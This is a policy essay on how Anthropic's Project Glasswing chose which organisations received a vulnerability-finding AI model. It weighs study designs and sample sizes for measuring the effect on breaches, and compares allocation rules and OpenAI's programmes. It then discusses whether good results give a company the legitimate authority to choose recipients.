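A second paper, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), reports a fall in attacks, but only in a simulation that models a developer, defenders and attackers as players in a game. Its best policy for a model like Mythos Preview gives defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The result follows from assumptions about attackers' behavior, which a study of breaches would have to investigate.

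### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

A better study would compare breaches at organisations that got the model with breaches at similar ones that did not. Events in 2026 created several unplanned comparisons. The table gives the number of breaches to expect if the model made no difference, assuming for illustration that 10% of organisations suffer a breach in a year.

| Comparison | Organisations | Length | Expected breaches |
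|---|---|---|---|
| April recipients against June recipients | About 50 against 150 | 8 weeks | 0.8 against 2.3 |
| Organisations that the government kept waiting | About 70 | About a month | 0.6 |
| Access interrupted by the June export order | Up to 200 | 19 days | 1 |
| Lottery among applicants | 430 winners, 430 losers | A year | 43 in each group |

The most obvious starting point is to compare breaches among the April and June recipients. Anthropic chose both groups, so it had judged both to be important. But the April group was mostly large technology companies, while the June group had many more operators of power, water and healthcare systems, which attract different attackers. Some launch partners had also been using the model for several weeks before April. With about one breach expected in the April group, the result would be mostly luck.

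The 70 or so organisations that Anthropic wanted to add in the spring, against the White House's wishes, make a more interesting comparison. Anthropic didn't choose to make them wait, so their delay doesn't reflect a view on its part that they needed the model less. However, their names are not public, and officials may have objected partly because of security worries about them. Some of them probably joined in June, which leaves only about a month of difference.

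The export order of 12 June took Mythos 5 from every recipient at once, for reasons unrelated to how well any of them was defending itself, which makes the break useful for estimating the model's effect. The 19 days without it might have noticeably changed the number of flaws that recipients found. The break would have had little visible effect on breaches, though, because the patches they had already installed stayed in place, especially if they could still use older models.

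A lottery would give a much better estimate. Organisations have been able to apply through an open form since October, and Red Team applications have been waiting longer than planned. Anthropic could check which applicants were eligible and then admit them in random order, so that those admitted earlier and later would differ only by chance. The main objection is that applicants admitted later would go without protection while they waited. This is less troubling when the company can't admit everyone at once anyway, but a useful study would need a gap of many months, and the waiting applicants could meanwhile get a similar model from OpenAI.

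Insurers could supply the data on breaches, since they record losses and have no stake in Anthropic's reputation. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used language models to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and extracted more than 150 events that hit several organisations at once, in addition to four catastrophes. A researcher could match such claims to a list of recipients, if Anthropic shared one. But large companies often bear the first part of a loss themselves, so many of their smaller breaches never become claims, and a claim may not record which flaw the attacker used. A few huge losses can also dominate the totals, so counting claims would be safer than adding up their value. For example, the breaches at Marriott and Capital One probably exhausted insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million.

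### Selection, shared software and a changing threat

Without a lottery, recipients differ from everyone else in ways that affect how often attackers break in. Before the launch, a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software had a 1.8% chance of being exploited within two months, compared with 0.9% for a flaw in other non-Chinese firms' software. Recipients may also have better security teams, which would make breaches less likely. And a model that helps its users notice intrusions could raise the number of breaches they report while lowering the number they suffer.

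Comparing each organisation with its own past does not solve this problem. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that incidents fell by 35% on average at 15 organisations after they adopted a set of security controls. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could partly reflect a quieter year, or organisations seeking help after an unusually bad one. The average also depends heavily on which organisations are included, since the fall was only 4–9% at the four financial firms.

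Comparing recipients with outsiders also misses the benefit they share through common software. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing benefits as much as a bank inside it. Anthropic reasonably cites this shared benefit in the programme's favour. But if Glasswing halved breaches for everyone, the comparison would show no effect.

Researchers could avoid part of this by comparing products instead of organisations. They would choose similar programs, some from makers that had access and some from makers that didn't, and count the breaches through each program across all its users. Attackers might still move from the better-protected programs to the others, which would make Glasswing look more effective than it was.

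The threat also changed during the year. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. In a comparison of breaches before and after April, this rise would make Glasswing look less effective, even if breaches would have risen further without it. Comparing recipients with non-recipients corrects for the rise only if it affects both groups equally. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so they probably affected poorly defended organisations most, and few of those are recipients. Glasswing could then look successful merely because its members had better basic security.

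### How many organisations a study would need

Suppose that 10% of organisations without the model suffer a breach in a year and that access halves this to 5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of organisations they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The second bracket measures how much the breach counts vary by luck. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many organisations.

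Glasswing had only about 200 members after the June expansion. With 200 organizations in each group, a study would miss a real halving of breaches about half the time. Researchers could use a much larger comparison group of nonmembers, but that would raise the chance of detecting the halving only to about two in three.

Suppose the smaller study found 20 breaches among outsiders and 10 among recipients. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 10 percentage points to no change. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) classifies such a result as inconclusive, because the interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter. Neither Anthropic nor its critics could cite it as proof that Glasswing had succeeded or failed.

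Assuming that the breach rate would halve is also optimistic. By Verizon's figures, preventing every breach that starts with an exploited flaw would only lower the rate from 10% to 6.9%. A study would need about 1,260 organisations in each group to detect that drop, and about 13,500 in each to detect a drop from 10% to 9%.

Even these numbers assume that breaches are independent, but the insurance claims show that they are not. One flaw in a shared program can expose many organisations in the same week, so ten breaches may be one event. If organisations came in clusters of ten that used the same software, and breaches within a cluster had a correlation of 0.05, the study would need 45% more organisations, or about 625 in each group instead of 430.

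## Comparing the chosen recipients with other ways of choosing

Premise 3 of the argument is that Anthropic's choice of recipients, and not just its model, caused the good results. Premise 4 is that nobody else who could feasibly have chosen the recipients would have done as well. The published totals cannot test either premise, because they all come from the one list that Anthropic used. Since nobody can yet show how many breaches Glasswing prevented, the most practical way to compare lists of recipients is to estimate how many extra patches each would have produced.

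The credit a developer deserves for allocation is the result with its chosen recipients minus the result with the best other feasible list, given the same model and number of places. A list is feasible if someone could have drawn it up at the time from organisations that would have accepted and could have met the security requirements. This standard is demanding because a developer would get slightly negative credit even for choosing the second-best list out of thousands. For premise 4, it is fairer to consider only lists that a real alternative chooser would have produced. Premise 3 is easier to satisfy because the chosen list only has to do better than a random draw from the eligible organisations.

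### Why a poor list can still produce a large total

The 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported in May come to about 200 for each partner. If another list of 50 organisations would have averaged 300, Anthropic's choice of recipients led to 5,000 fewer findings, and readers could not tell this from the announced total.

A strong model finds flaws in almost any large body of code, and generally finds more where there is more code. Anyone who gives the model to the companies with the most code will therefore report many flaws, even if those companies needed the least help.

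A developer can find many flaws with its model without relying on any recipients. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. They also found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and an attacker could have combined them. These results, like those of Anthropic's own open-source scans, are evidence that the models are good, but neither company had to choose recipients well to get them.

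### A worked example

Suppose a developer can admit either one large software vendor or several small ones. The large vendor would find 1,000 flaws with the model, but its good security team would have found 800 of them anyway. It would patch 90% of the other 200. A small vendor would find 150 flaws, only 15 of which it would have found anyway, but with few engineers it would patch only 40% of the other 135.

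| | Large vendor | One small vendor | Four small vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found with the model | 1,000 | 150 | 600 |
| Flaws it would have found anyway | 800 | 15 | 60 |
| Flaws found only because of access | 200 | 135 | 540 |
| Share of those that it patches | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Net patches | 180 | 54 | 216 |

If each vendor takes up one place, the large vendor is the better choice, with 180 net patches to a small vendor's 54. But if the developer can serve four small vendors with the resources needed for the large one, the small vendors are the better choice, with 216 net patches to 180, even though they have far fewer findings in total.

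The answer therefore depends on whether computing power or staff time is scarcer. Small vendors need less computing power because they have less code to scan, but checking a small vendor's application may take staff about as long as checking a large one's. Anthropic said in the spring that it had enough computing power, but its reviews of Red Team applicants were behind schedule in the autumn, so staff time may well have been the tighter limit.

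The ranking is also sensitive to the guesses. If the large vendor would have found 75% of its flaws anyway instead of 80%, its net result rises to 225 and it comes out ahead again. Helping recipients fix flaws can matter more than choosing between them. If the developer helped the small vendors with repairs and their patch rate rose to 60%, their result would rise to 324.

Weighting by the number of users can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the large vendor's software has 100 million users and each small vendor's has 5 million. Multiplying patches by users gives 18 billion for the large vendor and about 1.1 billion for the four small ones. The large vendor ranks higher whenever it has more than 1.2 times as many users as the average small vendor. This weighting assumes that a flaw is equally dangerous to every user, which is a poor assumption if, for example, a small vendor makes the software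 that controls a water plant.

### What each rule would favour

Anthropic's rule in June was close to choosing the organisations whose failure would expose the most people, given its estimate that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. This favours cloud companies, large infrastructure suppliers and makers of operating systems. It accounts for how many people a failure would expose but not for how much access would help. If a vendor with 100 million users would have found 95% of its flaws anyway, access helps with only the other 5%. A vendor with 20 million users that would have found none has more to gain, assuming similar numbers of flaws and similar patch rates.

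The opposite approach is to give priority to organisations that are least able to find flaws alone, such as small vendors, hospitals and volunteer-run open-source projects. They would find few of the flaws without the model, but they may also be unable to fix the ones it finds. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Giving such a small team a model that produces hundreds of reports could do more harm than good.

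OpenAI tries to avoid this by paying security researchers to work with maintainers through a scheme called Patch the Planet. The researchers check the findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before anything reaches the maintainer. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part by June. In a first five-day sprint, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review and the projects merged dozens of patches. The trial was too short to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that a rule favouring weak organisations can work if the developer also supplies labour.

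Choosing the organisations best able to patch would favour companies that own their code and employ engineers to maintain it. There is reasonable evidence for this rule, since customers of Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos. But companies that are good at fixing flaws are usually good at finding them too. In the worked example, the large vendor has the better patch rate, but giving it the model leads to extra patches for only 18% of the flaws that the model finds, compared with 36% for a small vendor.

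A lottery among eligible applicants favours nobody, which makes it a useful baseline for premise 3. Suppose 10 large and 90 small vendors like those in the example apply, and the developer has enough resources for ten large vendors. Choosing only large vendors gives 1,800 net patches, and choosing only small ones gives 2,160. A lottery would typically admit about 3 large and 28 small vendors, for 2,052 net patches. It would therefore beat the plausible but mistaken rule of choosing only large vendors and come within about 5% of the best rule, choosing only small ones. If the only limit were ten places, the lottery would do much worse. One large and nine small vendors would give 666 net patches, compared with 1,800 for ten large ones.

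A pure lottery could also leave out Microsoft or the Linux Foundation. A sensible version would admit the few organisations whose software nearly everyone runs, and draw lots for the remaining places. The guaranteed places would probably go to organisations much like Anthropic's launch partners, so Anthropic gets little credit for choosing them.

OpenAI's approach is to admit thousands of verified defenders without a fixed number of places, at least in the lower tier. This favours independent researchers, maintainers and small security firms that would never make a list of 50. Even small contributions from each would add up. If 5,000 people each contributed two net patches a year, they would match about 55 of the large vendors in the example.

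But wider access lets in more malicious people. If one verified individual in 1,000 were malicious, the 5,000 would include five attackers, and one of them might do more damage than many patches prevent. A short list has security problems too. According to Techzine, Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warns that organisations with access to such models could become attractive targets themselves.

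In practice, OpenAI's approach is broad only for its less capable or more heavily guarded tools. By early December, verified individuals could apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same safeguards for Blue members as for the general public. OpenAI reserved its specialised cyber models for approved organisations and required separate approval for the newest, GPT-6 Cyber. It also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a judgement about results much like Anthropic's. Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach by letting individuals apply for its lowest tier since October, and the two companies' rules now differ less than they did in April.

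A public body might give more weight than a company would to national security, geography or the needs of public services. The only real example so far is the White House, whose objection in the spring seems to have delayed access for about 70 organisations by roughly a month. At the rate of the first 50 partners, those organisations would have found about 14,000 serious flaws in that month. This is an upper estimate, because the later organisations may have had less code, and many of the findings would not have led to a quick patch. The officials may also have prevented some misuse, which nobody can count. The episode supports Anthropic only weakly on premise 4, because an agency with published duties and its own staff might behave differently from officials who were also in a dispute with the company.

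### What other programmes have reported

OpenAI has reported more fixes than Anthropic. Its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and 22 June. By then, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the company had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed.

These numbers are not comparable with Glasswing's, because Anthropic's 129,000 are verified flaws that partners found, while OpenAI counts fixes. OpenAI does not say how severe its roughly 570,000 findings were, or whether its two counts overlap. Codex Security also checks new changes as developers make them, so some of its findings may be mistakes that never reached a released product. An automatic check may also count a flaw as fixed because somebody deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. The 70,000 that people marked as fixed are the better number, but they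 average only about two per codebase.

The two companies also used different models on different code, so even with matching definitions, a comparison would not isolate the effect of how each allocated access. OpenAI's figures do show that a programme can report a very large number of fixes without hand-picking 50 organisations, which makes Anthropic's totals weaker evidence of its skill in choosing recipients.

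Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare were Glasswing partners, and in June OpenAI listed all four as partners that could build its models into their security products. ENISA, which reportedly joined Glasswing that month, also had an access agreement with OpenAI. This overlap makes it more likely that Glasswing's large recipients would have found many of their flaws without it. It also means that two developers can each choose recipients sensibly and still produce a bad overall allocation, in which some organisations get two strong models and others get none.

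Anthropic could run a much better comparison with data it already has or could request. The April and June recipients were different kinds of organisation, but they used the same models for part of the summer. For each kind, Anthropic could report how many flaws the recipients found, how many they patched, how many of those flaws older tools also find, and roughly how many people use the software. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the full list of recipients and separate results for most of them.

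### What organisations left out lose

Most organisations that could use such a model did not get one for months. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. Enterprise customers could first scan their code with Mythos 5 on 21 August, 136 days after the launch. Other organisations and individuals could apply for Mythos models from 6 October, 182 days after it.

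How much harm this delay did depends on what tools attackers had during it. Under the two-rate model's guessed rates for attackers, the chance that one finds a given flaw within 136 days is about 0.7% at the low rate and 17% at the high rate. For a small vendor with 150 flaws, attackers would find about one flaw on average at the low rate and about 25 at the high rate. If the low rate was right until August, the vendor lost little by waiting, because the restriction also kept the AI model from attackers. The greater harm would come later, if attackers catch up before the vendor has worked through its backlog.

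Late recipients also pay less. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8, and the output price fell in the same proportion. Some outsiders may not have needed Mythos to find their easier flaws. According to The Next Web, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But detecting a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this result offers only limited reassurance to those without access.

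Competitors of the recipients have a different complaint, that selective access puts them at a commercial disadvantage. Axios wrote in June that advantage in cybersecurity had long come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also came from access to models. Security vendors probably have the most at stake, because finding flaws is part of what they sell. The effect on banks is more indirect. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic had invited Fifth Third, an American regional bank. A rival bank without an invitation might have to spend more on testing to be as secure, but few customers would choose between the two on security unless one of the banks suffered a breach.

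The October rules reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recent credit for a published flaw or a recognised accreditation. Without such proof, Anthropic asks for at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A new firm may struggle to meet these requirements while its established competitors already have the model.

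If recipients' products become harder to break into, attackers may also turn to firms outside Glasswing. The shift that Mosk found among friendly researchers helps these firms, but a similar shift among attackers would hurt them, and nobody has yet measured whether that is happening.

### Whether fixing shared software protects outsiders too

Anthropic replies that outsiders benefit even without access to the model, because patches to shared software reach them too. How much they benefit depends on which software they use.

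Small banks are a good test, since they buy most of their technology. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reports that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk. Suppose the model could find 100 flaws in one such bank's systems: 60 in products from large vendors, 30 in products from small vendors and 10 in the bank's own setup. At the rates in the worked example, admitting the large vendors would lead to about 11 extra patches (60 × 20% × 90%), and admitting the small vendors would lead to about the same number (30 × 90% × 40%) from half as many flaws. Either way, the bank would benefit if it installed the patches, but its own 10 flaws would remain.

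So the reply is a good argument for admitting organisations whose code many others run. It does not show that Anthropic picked the right ones, and it applies poorly to some recipients. A bank that fixes its own code protects its own customers but does little for other banks' customers, unless it also uses the model on open-source software, as Glasswing's members may. The benefit has not yet shown up in the number of attacks, though Mosk's data are too noisy to rule out a moderate benefit.

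Both developers have also tried to reach outsiders through other companies' security products. In August OpenAI opened its most advanced cyber models to the firms in its partner programme. These firms' customers get the results but not the model, as in Anthropic's scheme. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI concedes that too many defenders still lack access to frontier models, and presents the programme as a way to close the gap.

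This could help a hospital or a small bank a lot, if it can afford the product. But it gives the partners an advantage over their competitors, because customers who want protection that uses the best models have a reason to buy from a partner. A security vendor outside both programmes would receive the same patches to Windows and Linux as everyone else, but could still lose its customers.

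## Whether good results can give anyone a right to choose

Suppose Glasswing prevented a thousand breaches, Anthropic's choice of recipients caused this, and no other feasible chooser would have prevented as many. Premises 1 to 4 would then be true. A water utility that Anthropic had turned down could accept all four and still ask why the company should decide who gets protection first. Premise 5 is that success itself gives Anthropic the right to keep choosing. Philosophers have long debated a similar claim, that people who know more about politics should have more political power.

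### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people should rule because they know best what to do. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in a debate on Cato Unbound, an online magazine. A doctor knows better than the patient which operation to perform, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. The doctor's skill is a good reason to consent. Similarly, Anthropic's results might be a good reason to put the company in charge of allocation, but somebody would still have to give it that authority.

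Estlund thinks a justification for power has to be acceptable to everyone whose point of view isn't crazy or vicious, including some people who are mistaken. Otherwise, he points out, Catholics would have the right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was.

Some of Anthropic's judgements would probably pass this test. Few reasonable people doubt that Microsoft's code runs on a vast number of machines, or that a model that writes working attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands. But someone also has to decide whether a bank should get access before a hospital, and whether flaws in allied countries matter more than flaws elsewhere. These are partly moral questions, and finding many flaws is no evidence that a developer will answer them well.

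Estlund's critics think his test proves too much. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, takes up Estlund's objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund argued that educated people may share other traits, connected with race or class for example, that damage their judgement, and that a reasonable person could think the damage outweighs the benefit of education. Mulligan answers that a reasonable person could have similar doubts about ordinary voters, and that an objection that defeats every plausible form of government, including democracy, must be unsound.

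If reasonable suspicion were enough to disqualify someone from choosing who receives the model, nobody could choose. A reasonable person could distrust Anthropic because of its commercial interest, the White House because of its legal dispute with Anthropic, or an industry body because large vendors run it. Yet giving the model to everyone or to no one is also a choice, and either would harm some people. This is a serious problem for anyone who would disqualify Anthropic merely because of its commercial interest.

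Mulligan's reply weakens the objection to Anthropic without establishing that the company has a right to choose. Estlund's own model of authority is a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and joint discussion tend to produce correct verdicts. People can see this without believing that the jurors are wiser than themselves. A public body that heard applicants and gave reasons could defend itself in the same way, but a company that decides privately has to ask outsiders to trust its judgement over their own.

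Jason Brennan argues only that incompetence is a reason to keep people from power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that universal suffrage and suffrage restricted to competent voters may both be unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less so. Caplan's post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him describing the expert/boss fallacy as treating expertise as a *sufficient* reason to hold power over others. Brennan can avoid this fallacy because he doesn't argue that competence gives anyone a right to power. On his view, a record of bad allocations could disqualify Anthropic, but a good record would only keep it eligible to choose who receives the models.

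Premise 4 may also be true for a reason that gives Anthropic little credit. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) notes that a less expert decision-maker with better options can do better than an expert with worse ones. Anthropic had the best options in April because only it had the model. A regulator might have allocated the model equally well but never had the chance, and being the only possible chooser doesn't make Anthropic a good one.

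### Desirable decisions and authorised decisions

The political theorists de Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Desirability, and Deficit in EU Governance*, reject output legitimacy, Scharpf's term for a right to decide that rests on solving problems. They follow the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who separated the question of how a governing body gets its authority from the question of what it should do with that authority. Good performance is relevant only to the second question. They call "output legitimacy" an oxymoron, because the point of legitimacy is that people can accept a law as properly made even if they think it is a bad law.

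De Jongh and Theuns compare two imaginary governments. The first scores 6 out of 10 for democratic participation and procedure and 3 for results, while the second scores 4 and 8. If good results can make up for weak participation, the second government is more *democratically* legitimate, which they find absurd.

De Jongh and Theuns consider the objection, which they attribute to Bhikhu Parekh, that citizens have little reason to recognise a government that cannot keep them physically safe. They partly accept it. They agree that a government that does nothing puts its existence at risk, and that beliefs about legitimacy and about performance influence each other over time. So results may matter in extreme cases, but not in the way premise 5 needs, where a better record gives a stronger right.

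A defender of Anthropic could also give up the word "legitimate" and argue that the best chooser should keep choosing because that would save the most people from attack. That argument may well be enough for an official deciding whether to intervene next month. It is less useful once people disagree about what counts as a good result. A hospital and a bank could agree on every figure and still disagree about who should have received the model first, and improving the chooser's record would not settle that disagreement.

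Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes an institution's justification from its legitimacy. This distinction fits a company better because it does not assume a government. Justifying an institution means answering objections to having one of that kind, by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the feasible alternatives. To be legitimate, the institution must also have the right relationship with the particular people it has power over, which in the tradition of John Locke depends mainly on their consent. Simmons argues that if someone imposed the minimal state imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick on a population by force, that state would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects, even if it protected everyone.

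Anthropic has this kind of relationship with its recipients. They signed up, so it may hold them to its security rules and cut off any that break the rules. It has no such relationship with the organisations it refuses, or with the people whose data those organisations hold. Good results would help justify a restricted programme, but they would not create a relationship with anyone outside it.

The usual reply to Simmons is that consent is too strict a standard. Most people never chose the state they live in, and Estlund objects that a theory based on actual consent leaves no state with a claim to obedience. By that standard, the White House would have no more authority over a refused utility than Anthropic has, but this would not give Anthropic any more authority. Most people who reject the consent theory do so because they think elections or fair procedures can give a government authority,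 and Anthropic has neither an electorate nor a procedure that outsiders helped to shape.

### Whether accepting the choice would serve the people refused

The most promising argument that good results can give someone authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it. The main test is whether obeying the authority would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgement would. For example, a hiker who wants to get home safely does better to obey a good mountain guide than to trust a map she reads badly. Raz adds that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

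Good results are direct evidence that Raz's test is met, so premise 5 is most likely to hold under this theory. Suppose a hospital applies for a restricted model, and Anthropic refuses because it doubts that the hospital can keep the model secure. The hospital has strong reasons not to let the model leak. If Anthropic is the better judge of which organisations are secure, the hospital follows those reasons better by accepting the refusal than by trying to get around it.

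The argument is weaker if the hospital is secure enough but Anthropic has put others ahead of it. The hospital then has most reason to protect its patients, and waiting does not help it do that. It also has some reason to let more urgent cases go first, and somebody has to set the order. But any chooser that all the applicants accepted could set it, so the need for an order is not a reason for Anthropic in particular to do so.

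Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives a careful version of Raz's argument and then limits it. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's weaker judgement, but this works only if they can reliably identify the expert. If identifying the expert is as hard as answering the original question, following the supposed expert is no improvement.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell from Anthropic's record that it is the expert. The company supplies most of the evidence, a refused applicant sees none of the competing applications, and knowledgeable people disagree even about whether Mythos was better than its rivals at finding flaws. A cloud provider with its own security researchers can judge some of this, but a small hospital cannot. Raz's test could therefore give Anthropic authority over some organisations but not others, which is much less than a general right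 to choose.

Viehoff also distinguishes having authority because of expertise from being the best candidate for an office that gets its authority from another source. A city may appoint its best engineer to run the water system, but citizens follow the water rules because the city has the authority to make them. If the city mistakenly appoints someone else, that person has the authority, not the best engineer. Similarly, excellent results would make Anthropic a strong candidate to run a public allocation scheme if a legislature created one.

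Raz's test is disputed even as an account of government authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that it fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, passing the test would not give Anthropic the same legitimacy as an elected government that wanted to choose differently.

### The emergency argument

At its launch, Anthropic called Glasswing an "urgent attempt" to use the model for defence, and wrote that "we need to act now". This suggests an argument from rescue. If a flood traps a town and only one person has a boat, the owner may decide without a vote whom to pick up first, and it would be wrong for others to take the boat or block its way.

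Estlund argues, under the name "normative consent", that if it would have been morally wrong for someone to refuse to accept an authority, that person can be under it without having been asked. In April, Anthropic could have asked outsiders to let it control access for a few months, since the alternatives were to release the model to everyone or to keep it from all defenders. It would have been hard to justify refusing that request, but much more reasonable to refuse to let the company choose indefinitely.

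The rescue argument does not depend on results, because the boat owner has the same permission on the first trip as on the tenth. Successful rescues do not turn that permission into authority over others. If the owner saves 40 people before the coastguard arrives, the coastguard should ask the owner about the currents but does not have to take the owner's orders.

Lazar (2022) similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that a good enough end can outweigh the objections to unauthorised power, but only if nobody can achieve something comparably valuable by less objectionable means. Even then, using such power leaves something to regret. In April there was probably no less objectionable alternative, because no public body had the model, the staff or a procedure for choosing recipients. By October Anthropic and the government were jointly reviewing applicants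 for the top tier, so a shared procedure had become feasible for at least some choices.

Anthropic has less claim to gratitude for reducing a danger it helped to create. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and the ability came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently. Other developers were expected to reach the same point within about a year. Both points reduce Anthropic's responsibility for the danger without removing it, since the company knew that its models were getting better at this work. That responsibility strengthens Anthropic's duty to help but gives it no more authority over the people it helps.

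### Results come after the first choice

Anthropic chose the launch partners before anyone could know how well they would use the model, so it could rely at most on a forecast based on its own scans and what it knew about the companies. According to Mosk, the number of the partners' published flaws nearly doubled in March, when they already had early access, and by June had passed four times the 2025 average. These results came after the decision to admit the partners, so they cannot have authorised it.

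Good results cannot authorise the choice retroactively either. De Jongh and Theuns discuss a similar case, the EU's change to how it selects the president of the European Commission. Some people thought the new method more democratic, but it would be anachronistic to judge José Manuel Barroso by it, since governments had appointed him under the old one. By the same reasoning, good figures from July do not change who had the right to decide in April.

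The defender's best answer is to base the right on reliability rather than past results. A jury has authority before it reaches a verdict because people have reason to expect that trials usually work. Results would then be evidence of reliability, so the record from one round could support a choice in the next, and the more similar the rounds are, the stronger that support would be.

The April and June recipients were different kinds of organisation, so a good record with Microsoft and Cisco is weak evidence about how to choose between two water utilities.

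The record was also short. Even if none of the 50 or so early recipients had misused or leaked the model by June, the 95% upper limit on each recipient's risk would be about 5.8%, assuming equal and independent risks (0.942 to the power of 50 is about 0.05). At that limit, about nine of 150 new recipients would be expected to cause an incident over a similar period. The true number was probably far lower, but 50 organisations without an incident were too few to show that.

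Finally, a developer sees results only from the organisations it admits. A bank similarly finds out which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Anthropic can discover that an organisation it admitted wasted or leaked the model, but it has no such way to discover that one it refused would have fixed hundreds of flaws. Its record therefore provides the least evidence about refusals, which are the decisions that most need defending.

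One round of access with good results supports admitting similar organisations on similar terms, and perhaps letting the same people screen them for security. It gives much less support to admitting a new kind of recipient, sharing a more dangerous model or refusing someone access.

If good results created the right, poor results should remove it, which would make the right very unstable. A utility refused access in June would have to wait for the October figures to learn whether it had ever had a reason to accept the refusal. Anthropic's admission in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough would have weakened its claim to the right in the same week that it enlarged the programme. But Anthropic blamed the difficulty of dealing with the flaws found, so a defender could say that the choice of recipients was sound.

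A right based on a reliable procedure is less easily lost after a bad result. One wrong verdict is not a reason to replace the jury system, although a long run of them would be. But Anthropic's April choice had no public procedure behind it that could justify giving the company the benefit of the doubt after a bad round. Its emergency permission would also end if evidence showed that the list was doing more harm than good, because the permission existed only to prevent harm.

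### The reply that a company is only selling its own product

Anthropic could avoid this debate by arguing that it is a company deciding who gets its product. It paid to build the model, and nobody had a claim on it beforehand. A locksmith doesn't need a public vote to refuse to teach a stranger how to open safes. On this view, a rejected applicant is no worse off than if Anthropic had never built the model, so Anthropic is not exercising a power that it has to justify.

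Lazar's account shows where this reply works. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. All such power needs some justification, but the standard can be easy to meet. For example, someone who does not return another person's love has power over that person but needs no licence for it, because everyone may decide for themselves whom to love. The standard is also lower when little is at stake. It becomes demanding when the stakes are high and the powerful party governs, which means settling, implementing and enforcing an institution's rules. Lazar thinks private companies govern when they fill a gap that states have left, as social media platforms do with online speech.

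In Lazar's view, a company that governs in this way must use its power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have a right to use that power at all. He rejects the idea that competence gives it that right. Using power well may give someone a strong claim to authority, he writes, but the wider political community still has to license it.

It is less clear that Anthropic governs than that a platform does when it polices what billions of people post. Anthropic writes and enforces rules for its recipients, but it does not tell a utility it has refused what to do. The stakes were high, however, and in the spring those it refused had no equal substitute. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, while the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1.

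Choosing who receives a model can also leave those excluded worse off than if the model did not exist, for example if attackers turn from the recipients' products to theirs. The locksmith who only refuses to teach does not harm people in this way. So Anthropic's choices about critical infrastructure in those months seem close to governing, while its refusal of an ordinary marketing firm seems like declining a sale. Its power has shrunk as OpenAI has offered similar models, although an organisation that both companies turn down may still be unable to get such a model elsewhere.

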